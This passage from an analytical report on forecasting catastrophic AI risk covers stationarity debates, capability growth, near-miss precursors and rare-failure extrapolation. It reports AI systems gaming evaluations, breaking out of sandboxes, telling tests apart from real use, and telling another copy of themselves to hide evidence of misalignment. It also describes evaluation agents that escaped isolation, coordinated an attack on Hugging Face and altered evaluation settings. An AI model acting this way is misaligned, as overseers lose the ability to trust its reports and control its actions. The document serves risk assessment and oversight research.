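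Some climate researchers keep the return period but define the 100-year level as the level that a temperature or flood is expected to exceed once, on average, over the next hundred years. Rootzén and Katz point out that the chance of at least one exceedance is then always about 63%. That is too high a chance to accept when designing against a catastrophe. Their own measure lets the engineer choose the acceptable chance.

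### The dispute over stationarity

Hydrologists have disagreed for nearly twenty years about whether to model change at all. They call a river's flow stationary if its statistical properties stay the same over time, even though the flow itself rises and falls. *Stationarity is dead* (Milly, Betancourt and colleagues, 2008) observed that engineers throughout the developed world had designed and run water systems on the assumption of stationarity, and argued that climate change had made that assumption unfit as the default.

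Montanari and Koutsoyiannis (2014), in *Modeling and Mitigating Natural Hazards*, replied that stationarity was "immortal". Their main argument is that a trend is worth including in a model only if it removes more error than it adds. Including a trend makes predictions less biased if the trend is real and the model describes it properly, but it also adds parameters that must be estimated from the same data, which makes the predictions more variable.

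The added error can be large even with a long record. Rootzén and Katz fitted a falling trend to 75 years of winter rainfall at Manjimup in Western Australia. Their design life level for 2011 to 2060, at a 5% risk, was 121 millimetres of rain in a day, with a standard error of 36 millimetres. The standard error doesn't account for the possibility that the trend isn't a straight line.

Montanari and Koutsoyiannis also say that analysts should use a changing model only if they know a mechanism that makes the statistics change predictably, such as documented urban development in a river basin. Their companion paper, *Negligent killing of scientific concepts* (Koutsoyiannis and Montanari, 2015), criticizes other scientists for using "nonstationarity" as a synonym for change, and suggests asking whether anyone can predict the change in deterministic terms. If nobody can, they prefer a stationary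 model with a wider margin of uncertainty. *Risks from dismissing stationarity* adds that trends in long climate records tend to reverse, and that projecting a trend can make an estimate seem more precise than it is.

In *Stationarity is undead*, Serinaldi and Kilsby (2015) applied the argument to three American rivers that earlier studies had used to illustrate changing models. They added confidence intervals and examined how much the results depended on the analyst's choice of trend. They concluded that when the analyst picks the shape of the trend by fitting it to the record, the model may predict extreme floods no better than a stationary one, and that a badly chosen shape can produce physically inconsistent results. They also noted that such a model assumes the trend will hold for the entire life of the structure. Risk B's three paths show how much can depend on that assumption.

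Milly, Betancourt and colleagues replied to their critics in *On Critiques of 'Stationarity is Dead'* (2015). They agreed that a trend model adds uncertainty and that the flood record alone can't identify the effects of climate change. They had never proposed fitting trends from that record alone. But they thought their critics were guarding against only one mistake, seeing a trend where none exists. An engineer can also miss a real trend because random variation hides it, and may discover it only when the dike is decades old.

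Milly and colleagues also found the critics' advice inconsistent. Anyone who widens the margin of uncertainty for the future because the climate may change is already treating the future as statistically different from the past. They admitted that nobody had yet found a suitable successor to stationarity.

The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Both would use a changing model when analysts understand the cause and can predict its course, and both distrust a curve fitted to a flood record alone. They disagree about what to do when analysts have good reason to expect change but can't reliably forecast its size. AI hazards are such a case, so neither side's advice settles how to treat them.

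A large test on real floods mostly supports the critics. *Predicting nonstationary flood frequencies* (2017) split each of 1,250 American records of yearly peak flow in half, fitted three models to the first half, and checked their predictions against the second. One model had no trend, another extended the fitted trend into the future, and a third used the trend only to estimate conditions at the end of the first half, then held them constant. Overall, the model without a trend predicted best, and extending the trend was rarely the best choice. But where people had physically altered the river basin, the third model did much better than the other two.

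The third approach updates the estimate of today's hazard without forecasting how the hazard will change. An assessor who applied it to risk B at the end of year five would hold the yearly chance at 0.16% and get a 0.8% chance for the next five years. That estimate would be right if the yearly chance stopped growing, and about five times too high if the yearly chance halved every year. If the yearly chance kept doubling, the true figure would be 9.6%, twelve times the estimate.

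The flood test can't show how common such errors would be for AI. Most rivers change slowly compared with their natural variation, so a model without a trend has an advantage that it might not have with a hazard that doubled every year. The updated model also used actual floods to estimate conditions at the end of the first half, and no such record exists for catastrophic AI harms.

American rainfall standards are heading for a similar compromise. Engineers design drains and other infrastructure using official estimates of how often heavy rain will fall, and the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) is preparing a new set called Atlas 15. A trial version for Montana used statistical models in which rainfall risk changes over time, and NOAA added projections from climate models. However, NOAA (2025) planned a full release with only present-day estimates. The *Daily Herald*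 reported that work on the projections had been on hold for months after the Commerce Secretary ordered a review. Designers would then know today's rainfall risk more accurately, but would have to decide for themselves how it might change during a drain's lifetime.

### Capability in place of the calendar

The exception in the flood test suggests looking for the cause of a change instead of extending a line through past years. Statisticians call a measured cause of this kind a covariate. TU Delft explains that an analyst can let the parameters of an extreme-value distribution depend on a physical quantity as well as on time. For a growing town, the location parameter might be

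μ = a + b × u

where u is the share of the river basin that people have built over, a is the value for untouched land, and b is the effect of building. If the town stops growing, u stops rising and so does the predicted flood. A trend tied to the calendar would carry on upwards.

A cause can also affect small and large events differently. *Nonstationary Flood Frequency Analysis for Urban Watersheds Using Open-Source Bayesian Software* (2026) examines 96 years of floods on Brays Bayou, a stream in Houston where the average flood jumped around 1968 as the city spread. A model that includes this change estimates today's two-year flood to be 48% larger than a model that assumes no change does, but the two models give nearly the same estimates for the rarest floods because the location and scale parameters moved in opposite directions. By analogy, a rise in everyday AI incidents would not by itself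 prove that catastrophic ones had become more likely.

Another option is to simulate the cause instead of fitting a trend. *Flood frequency hydrology with a non-stationary, climate-informed weather generator* (Vorogushyn, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) bases its flood estimates on simulated weather that matches a changing climate. This moves the assumption about change from the floods to the climate, which scientists understand much better.

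For AI, the obvious covariate is capability. A simple model would make the hazard rate proportional to a power of it:

p_t = p₀ × (C_t / C₀)^b

Here C_t measures what AI systems can do in year t, C₀ and p₀ are the starting capability and the starting yearly chance, and b is how strongly the hazard responds to capability. If capability doubled every year and b were 1, this would reproduce risk B for as long as p_t stayed well below 100%. Tying the hazard to capability instead of the calendar helps because assessors can observe capability. If they saw it level off in year five, they would have a reason to move from B's first path to its second without waiting for a disaster.

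Using the model would require a measure of capability that stays reliable as systems improve. METR's task-completion measure is already unreliable at its upper end (see section 1). The measure would also have to track the abilities that matter for the harm being assessed. Skill at fixing software, for example, is probably more relevant to a cyberattack than to a biological attack.

The exponent b is harder to obtain. For a flood, an analyst can estimate the effect of construction by comparing years with more and less of it. Nobody can do the same for an event that has never happened. An assessor could fit b to smaller incidents, but Brays Bayou shows why this might mislead. The alternative is to derive b from scenarios, as in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. The value of b matters because a tenfold rise in capability would roughly triple the hazard rate at b = 0.5, but would raise it tenfold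 at b = 1 and a hundredfold at b = 2.

The hazard might also not follow a smooth power law. If an attack needs several difficult steps and AI systems can manage all but one, the added hazard could stay near zero through years of progress and then jump when they master the last step. Data from before the jump would suggest that b is close to zero.

The hazard also depends on propensity and access (see section 1), attackers' intentions and defences against attacks. These can change independently of capability or in response to it, as when a developer adds safeguards because a model has become more dangerous. The value of b would then depend on how developers behave, and could change if they or their regulators acted differently.

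Finally, the assessor needs a forecast of capability for every year in the window, with its uncertainty. Without one, the assessor can use a covariate to help update the hazard rate each year, but can't calculate the later terms in the formula. Section 6 examines how fast AI capability, use and safeguards have been changing.

This evidence doesn't yet meet Montanari and Koutsoyiannis's conditions for using a single growth curve for catastrophic AI harm, because the mechanism is known only in outline. Their fallback is a constant rate with wide uncertainty. For a hazard like B, the uncertainty range would have to include ten-year chances of both 0.1% and 9.9%, which is too wide to show whether A or B is the larger risk. Calculating the loss separately for cases where growth continues, stops or reverses at least shows which assumption the ranking depends on.

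## How fast AI hazards are changing

To choose between growth, levelling off and decline, an assessor needs to know how fast the hazard rate is moving now. Nobody can observe the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe, but an assessor can break it into four factors and look for evidence on each:

hazard rate = U × M × K × F

- U is use, the number of tasks a year that people give to AI systems.
- M is misbehaviour, the share of those tasks in which the system, or the person using it, attempts something seriously harmful.
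- K is the chance that such an attempt would end in catastrophe if nothing stopped it. It rises with capability.
- F is the share of those attempts that safeguards fail to stop.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose AI systems carry out a billion tasks a year and one in a million involves a harmful attempt. One harmful attempt in ten thousand would end in catastrophe if nothing stopped it, and safeguards miss one in ten of those. The hazard rate is then 1% a year.

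Because the factors multiply, their growth rates add if we count growth in doublings. If use doubles in a year (+1), K quadruples (+2) and misbehaviour falls to an eighth of its old rate (−3), the sum is zero and the yearly chance stays at 1%. Better behaviour can therefore offset greater capability, but only if it keeps improving as fast as the other factors combined grow.

### Capability

METR's task-length measure, described in section 1, has the best-documented growth rate. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) reports that the length of software tasks the best models can complete with a 50% success rate rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is a 180-fold rise in 23 months, or one doubling about every 93 days. A curve fitted to many models gives a slower pace. In January 2026, METR (2026) calculated a doubling time of 197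 days over the whole record and 131 days for models since 2023.

The 93-day figure depends heavily on its last point, the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives that estimate a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The doubling time would be 111 days at the bottom of that range and 70 days at the top. In January, Cotra, a METR researcher, predicted that the record would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by early March thought that forecast was much too low.

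Later models have been even harder to measure. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden methods. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave the model a task length of about 11 hours. Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave over 270. At a 131-day doubling time, the gap between the lowest and highest figures equals about 20 months of progress. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

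The growth rate seems more trustworthy than the individual lengths. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while one plausible systematic error shifted the lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Even a reliable doubling time doesn't show how fast the hazard grows. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were nearly equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The exponent b in section 5, which links capability to hazard, may vary with task length.

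AI models also perform better on tests than at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks at an 80% success rate were 33 times those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times those in Google's. Naam also found that the gap was widening, so the growth rate for messy real-world tasks, which presumably include most of the steps towards a catastrophe, may be lower than METR's.

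*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published in November, adds longer and more open-ended tasks. Its full title also describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that models did worse on tasks that called for judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

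The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous high, according to *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November. Epoch had estimated the trend since September 2024 at about 14 points a year. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models, including the two at the top of the index, real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

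Progress on the ECI became roughly twice as fast in 2024, when companies introduced "reasoning" models that work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI found an acceleration around then in three measures of programming and mathematics, but none in a fourth that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools. METR estimated that progress on Anthropic's internal version of the index had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thought AI's help with research had probably driven much of the gain, but had no decisive evidence.

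Anthropic may simply have benefited from reasoning models later than OpenAI did. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist points out on the forum LessWrong that each company sped up about twofold once, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. The explanation matters for a long window because AI that speeds up AI research could keep accelerating progress, while catching up with a rival gives a company only a single speedup.

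An assessor can't convert ECI points directly into hazard. The index measures differences on a constructed scale, so a model that scores 174 isn't necessarily twice as capable as one that scores 87, and nobody knows how many points would double K.

### The jump in pretraining loss

A third measure, pretraining loss, suggests a much sharper acceleration. It measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's figures and proposed, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), that developers use the measure to set shared safety standards. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after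 that, about seven times as fast.

If the hazard followed this curve, an assessor working in January 2026 would have missed the change, and one working in December would have less than a year of data for a long forecast. The faster pace may not last, or may not mean what it seems to, for at least two reasons. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. On that account, much of the jump came from clearing a backlog. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. The blogger doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the test sample is small.

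Loss also doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and carry out tasks. Kaplan (2026) stressed this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* when publishing Anthropic's own loss curve in December. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. At 14 points a year, that difference equals about a year and a half of progress.

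So far, the ECI shows no break in 2026 to match the one in loss. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR has hypothesized that this mismatch may arise because models differ in how much they gain from longer outputs. Until someone explains the mismatch, an assessor's estimate of how fast capability is growing will depend on which measure they choose.

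### Use

ChatGPT grew from about 200 million weekly users in mid-2024 to 800 million in late 2025, according to the Government Office for Science, doubling twice in about 16 months. Growth has slowed since. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, about 1.5 times as many as a year earlier. Google's Gemini app grew at nearly the same rate, from 650 million monthly users to more than a billion, as PPC Land reported in October 2026.

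A count of users probably understates the growth in exposure. Somebody who asked a chatbot three questions a day in 2024 may now have agents that take hundreds of actions an hour, but still counts as one user. Companies also use internal agents that belong to no user, for example to write code or run tests. Unlike the published user figures, a better measure would count tasks or agent-hours and separate those with access to money, networks or laboratories.

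### Misbehaviour

The most encouraging recent figures come from Anthropic. In November 2026 its staff tested models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, as Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. That is a thirteenfold fall, or 3.7 halvings. If M as a whole had fallen that much in a year, it would have cancelled several doublings of capability and use.

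Not every developer's models have improved in this way. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model METR had evaluated with its standard test setup. OpenAI also told METR of incidents in which the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misalignment.

METR nevertheless found some reassurance in this, because misbehaviour that obvious is easy to detect, and OpenAI's willingness to report it suggests that the company would also have noticed worse tendencies. METR added that it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. By this reasoning, a fall from 39% to 3.1% could mean that models behave better or that they hide misbehaviour better, and the rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

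Test awareness makes the problem worse. Mythos 5.2 raised the possibility of a test more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic said this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), found that a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Test awareness extends beyond Claude. In a November 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor compared 19 alignment tests with 36 capability tests and found that recent models can increasingly tell the two apart, often because the surroundings looked fake or the temptation looked planted.

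If a model suspected a test in 96% of scenarios, behaved perfectly in all of those, and still misbehaved in 3.1% of scenarios overall, it would be misbehaving in 78% of the scenarios where it suspected nothing. The overall rate would understate that figure by a factor of 25, which is larger than the improvement Anthropic measured. This is an extreme case, because the 96% and 3.1% figures come from different tests, and a model can consider that it might be in a test without changing its behaviour. Tests could also overstate misbehaviour if a model did things in them that it would not do with real systems.

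The behavior these tests count is also much milder than the M in the formula. Taking a file from outside a sandbox is a sign of bad propensities, but nobody has measured how often a model that does so would attempt something catastrophic.

### Safeguards and downloadable models

F doesn't have even an imperfect series of yearly figures. Developers test their own safeguards, but an average across all AI use would have to include open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that users can remove the guardrails from such models. Some open-weight models have few guardrails to begin with. GLM-5.2, for example, refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability.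 On safety, it didn't*.

Even if few harmful attempts use models without safeguards, those attempts can make up most of the ones that get through. If 2% of harmful attempts use such models and safeguards stop 99% of the rest, two thirds of the attempts that get through come from the unguarded models. Making the other models' safeguards ten times better would reduce the total by only 30%. This calculation is simplified, since open-weight models are less capable than the best closed ones. People with bad intentions may also prefer open-weight models, which would increase the unguarded share.

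How far open-weight models trail closed ones is therefore a useful substitute for measuring F directly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate that the best open-weight model had the cyber capabilities of closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Across capabilities in general, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026, up from three months in its October 2025 estimate. The evidence that the gap is closing is mixed, but every estimate is under a year.

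If open models stay about six months behind closed ones, a two-year assessment of cyberattacks has to cover a year and a half in which anyone can run, without safeguards, a model as capable as today's best closed ones. An assessment that ends at a company's next release would leave out most of that period.

Safeguards can also weaken because models become more capable. One safeguard is reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, which works only if the model needs to write it out. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures how long a task GPT-6 Astra can do without written reasoning, and estimates roughly 15 to 40 minutes. The researchers' earlier median forecast was that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. A growing ability to reason without writing would raise both K and F, so an assessor who extrapolated the two separately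 could rely on a safeguard that was weakening as models improved.

### Adding the growth rates

Here are the figures with the clearest trends, expressed in doublings.

| Factor | Measure used | Change | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| K, catastrophe per attempt | METR task length, at b = 1 | doubles every 131 days | +2.8 a year |
| U, use | OpenAI's weekly users | 1.5 times as many in a year | +0.6 a year |
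| M, misbehaviour | Anthropic's sandbox test, Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 | 39% to 3.1% | −3.7 |
| F, safeguards that fail | no usable series | unknown | taken as 0 |

If we treat the fall in misbehaviour as one year's change, the sum is −0.3, which would mean the hazard rate fell by about a fifth in a year when capabilities advanced very quickly.

That result is fragile. Mythos 5.2's 3.1% barely improved on the 3.3% that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had already reached on the same test. If misbehaviour now stays flat, the sum is +3.4 and the hazard rate grows about tenfold a year. To offset that growth, the sandbox rate would have to fall to about 0.3% in the next year and 0.03% the year after. Checking rates that low takes far more test runs than checking a rate of 3% (see section 7).

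The choice of b matters just as much. At b = 0.5, capability adds 1.4 doublings instead of 2.8, and the hazard rate grows about fourfold if misbehaviour stays flat. These calculations are not forecasts, because each uses a number from one company or one set of software tasks. But they show that the published trends are compatible with a hazard that shrinks slightly, one that resembles risk B, or one that grows much faster.

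### Learning from near misses

Growth rates don't measure the hazard's current level, and section 3 showed that a few quiet years reveal little about it. The nuclear industry faced a similar difficulty because severe accidents were too rare for their number to give a good estimate of the risk. Since 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has run a programme that studies accident precursors, which are events that could have damaged a reactor's core if more had gone wrong.

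The method starts from an actual event at a plant. Analysts take the failed equipment as given, list the remaining barriers to core damage, and estimate the chance that all of them would have failed too. This is the event's conditional probability of core damage. The Commission counts an event as a precursor if this probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand. In 2002, for example, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining. Analysts put the conditional probability of core damage at about 6 in 1,000.

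A simple estimate of the accident rate adds up these probabilities and divides by the period of operation:

rate ≈ (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / T

where each p is one precursor's conditional probability and T is the number of reactor-years. Suppose 500 reactor-years produced no core damage but 20 precursors at 1 in 1,000 and 100 at 1 in 10,000. The probabilities sum to 0.03, which gives a rate of one accident in about 17,000 reactor-years. The empty record alone would support only an upper bound of about one in 170. Near misses therefore add a great deal of information, as long as the conditional probabilities are sound.

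Analysts have good data on many component failures in nuclear plants because operators regularly test pumps, valves and backup generators and record how often each fails. Engineers also know how the parts connect, and can account for a single cause, such as a flood, that disables several at once.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is an obvious candidate for the same treatment. AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their cybersecurity skills. METR, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*, said five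 agents also ran commands on its research computers and changed evaluation settings.

Several barriers had therefore failed, including the agents' isolation and whatever training should have stopped them from attacking a real company. More would have had to go wrong for the incident to become a catastrophic loss of control.

| Further step | What could inform its probability | Status |
|---|---|---|
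| The agents pursue a goal that sets them against people for a long time | tests of propensity, weakened by test awareness | mostly a guess |
| People can't shut them down or remove them from other computers | exercises with realistic systems | a guess |
| The agents then cause harm on a catastrophic scale | scenarios and expert judgement | a guess |

If each step had a 1 in 10 chance, given the ones before it, the conditional probability of catastrophe would be 1 in 1,000, and the incident would be a significant precursor by the Commission's standard. If each had a 1 in 100 chance, the probability would be one in a million, barely enough for the incident to count as a precursor. We know the early steps happened, but we can't tell from the incident which set of guesses is closer.

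The steps probably aren't independent either. Agents that can coordinate an attack may also find it easier to resist removal, and copies of one model are likely to share the same flaws. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps as if they were independent would then underestimate the overall probability.

The right denominator for a rate of precursors isn't obvious. Reactor-years suit power plants, which are few and change slowly. For AI, calendar years, tests and agent-hours would give different rates, and the number of agents may have grown several times over within one year. Assessors would also have to decide whether to count the break-in and the commands on OpenAI's own computers as one precursor or two.

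Even so, precursor counts could reveal a trend. If an assessor applies the same wrong conditional probability to every similar incident, the error cancels when they divide one year's total by the previous year's. A rising count would then show that the product of use, misbehaviour and failed safeguards was growing, although K remained unknown. This would work only if companies reported incidents consistently, because the count might also rise if they started looking harder.

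### Growth paths to 2030

In June 2026, the Government Office for Science published five scenarios for how AI might develop over the next few years. They follow three capability paths. In the slowest, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks by 2030. In the middle one, it matches most people at most cognitive tasks, and in the fastest, it outperforms experts at virtually all of them.

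The two slowdown scenarios are the most useful for risk assessment because AI capabilities follow the same path in both, but the harm differs. In "Slow Burn", few people adopt AI and security measures contain most harms. In "Open Frontier", capable models are widely available, adoption is significant and harms are difficult to contain with security measures. According to the report, AI-enabled cyberattacks or systems operating outside human control could do significant harm even if capabilities don't improve dramatically.

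The four-factor formula gives the same result. If K stopped growing today but use kept rising by half each year, the hazard rate would be about five times as high in four years, provided misbehaviour and safeguards stayed the same. Evidence that capability growth is slowing would therefore justify assuming that the hazard rate will grow more slowly, but not that it will stay constant.

At the other extreme, extending METR's trend for four years at b = 1, with the same growth in use, would multiply the hazard rate more than ten thousandfold. A hazard rate of 0.01% a year today would pass 100% a year before the end of 2030. Anyone who expects the trend to continue must think that today's hazard is extremely small, that the hazard responds much less than proportionally to task length, or that better behaviour and safeguards will offset most of the growth. At b = 0.25, the increase would be about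 35-fold, still enough to change most rankings.

The Government Office for Science gives no likelihoods for its scenarios, and says that the future could combine several of them or move from one to another. It also leaves out anything the British government might do in response, so that officials can use the scenarios to test policies. An assessor calculating an expected loss has to supply both the likelihoods and the government's response.

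Better data could narrow some of this range. Researchers already measure capability and use, if imperfectly, and could also track agent-hours and near misses. But no series of observations exists for the step from a harmful attempt by a capable system to a catastrophe, so assessors can only estimate K from scenarios. If their estimate is off by the same factor every year, the growth rate will still be correct, but the expected loss in every window will be off by that factor. That error can change whether AI ranks above or below a flood or a pandemic, whichever window the assessor chooses.

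## Forecasting rare model failures by number of uses

The misbehaviour rates in section 6 were a few per cent or more. A failure a million times rarer could still happen every day in a widely used model, and ordinary tests would almost certainly miss it. But developers have an advantage over flood engineers because they can ask a model the same question thousands of times and measure how close it comes to failing, without waiting for a disaster. The resulting forecasts cover a number of uses instead of a number of years.

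### Uses as a clock

A deployed model can fail each time somebody uses it, so the natural measure of its exposure (see section 1) is the number of uses. Suppose a model fails seriously once in every billion uses, on average. At a million uses a day, it would fail seriously every 1,000 days on average, while the same model at a hundred million uses a day would do so every 10 days.

| Uses a day | Average wait | Expected failures in a year | Chance of at least one in 30 days |
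|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,000 days | 0.37 | 3% |
| 10 million | 100 days | 3.7 | 26% |
| 100 million | 10 days | 37 | 95% |

If a model fails on average once in a billion uses, a company that runs a 30-day trial at a million uses a day has a 97% chance of seeing no failure. If it then releases the model to everyone and use rises to a hundred million a day, it should expect three failures in the next 30 days.

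A test set usually covers a much shorter period of use than a trial. A model used a hundred million times a day handles about 1,160 queries a second, so a test of 1,000 queries covers less than one second of deployment. By the calculation in section 3, 1,000 queries without a failure put an upper bound of about 0.3% on the failure rate, which would still allow 300,000 failures a day. Showing that the rate is below one in a billion would take about three billion queries without a failure. Events that developers never saw during development are therefore likely to become prominent after release, as *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

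Counting in uses also keeps growth in use separate from changes in the model. If a failure occurs once in 100 billion uses and the model is used 100 million times a day, reaching 100 billion uses would take 1,000 days at constant use, but about 670 days if use grew by half each year. An assessor can forecast the failure by number of uses, then convert the result into dates for any plausible growth path.

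### Replaying real conversations

Running much larger tests can lengthen the window. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that starts from recent ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. Researchers delete the old model's reply, have the unreleased model write a new one, and use AI graders to count 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. Their forecasts differed from the rates they measured after release by a median factor of 1.5.

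Some forecasts were much worse. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) includes a forecast for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the true figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test environment and the real one. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

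Replaying real conversations also reduces the test-awareness problem from section 6. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts, it labeled at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations and about 5% of simulated ones.

Even so, OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A behaviour at that limit would happen 500 times a day if users sent a hundred million messages daily. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a test of a million conversations, and an assessor has to extrapolate to estimate how often anything rarer happens.

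### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), by a team mostly from Anthropic, proposes a way to forecast failures from a test in which none occurred. Because a model chooses its words partly at random, a query that gets a safe answer now may get a harmful one on the next attempt. The share of attempts that produce the harmful behaviour is the query's elicitation probability, p. This probability can distinguish a query that fails once in a hundred attempts from one that fails once in a trillion, while a test that takes one answer per query records only a pass or a fail.

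The forecast then takes five steps:

1. Measure p for every query in the test set.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. A higher score means a riskier query.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, estimate S, the share of all queries that would score higher. For the highest score among 1,000 queries, S is about 1 in 1,000.
4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, through those ten points. The slope a is negative because higher scores are rarer.
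5. To forecast the riskiest of n queries, set S to 1/n. The line gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a, and p = exp(−exp(−ψ)) converts the score back into a probability.

The transformation is useful because p can't exceed 1 and may vary by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten), while the score can take any value and always converts back into a valid probability. The line is justified if the highest scores behave like the ξ = 0 case in section 4. Jones and colleagues give reasons to expect this, partly by analogy with how regularly models improve with more training, but they don't prove it.

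In this invented example of a 1,000-query test, the ten riskiest queries cover roughly the first two rows of the table, and the values in the remaining rows come from the line.

| How rare the query is | Score ψ | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.63 | 1 in 1,000,000 | test |
| 1 in 1,000 | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 | test |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.81 | about 1 in 460 | forecast |
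| 1 in 100,000 | −1.41 | about 1 in 60 | forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | −1.00 | about 1 in 15 | forecast |

A developer who sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly see no failure. But the riskiest query in a million is forecast to produce the harmful behaviour once in every 15 attempts.

Jones and colleagues call this highest probability the worst-query risk. They also forecast the behaviour frequency, which is the share of queries whose p exceeds a chosen level, and the aggregate risk, which is the chance that at least one of n answers shows the behaviour. The aggregate risk comes from the general formula in section 5, with queries in place of years, and it can be high even if no single query is dangerous. If each of a hundred million queries has a one in a hundred million chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

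### How accurate the forecasts were

For the misuse tests, an AI model wrote queries designed to draw out information that a model should withhold, with 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. Jones and colleagues measured the probability of a particular harmful answer to each query. They then used a small sample of queries to forecast the highest probability in a large sample, and compared the forecast with the true value.

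Of the misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within one order of magnitude of the true risk. Across all the sample sizes tested, the figure was 72%. The average miss was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28% must have missed by more than three on average. The average error in the probability itself was below 0.02, so many of these misses probably made little practical difference, such as a forecast of one in a trillion when the true risk was one in a billion.

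The direction of an error also matters, because an underestimate falsely reassures developers. The table compares the method, which fits a line to the top ten scores, with a simpler one that fits a log-normal distribution to all the scores.

| Measure | Line through the top ten | Log-normal fit to all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk underestimated (misuse) | 34% of forecasts | 72% of forecasts |
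| Average miss, worst-query risk (misuse) | 1.7 orders of magnitude | 2.4 |
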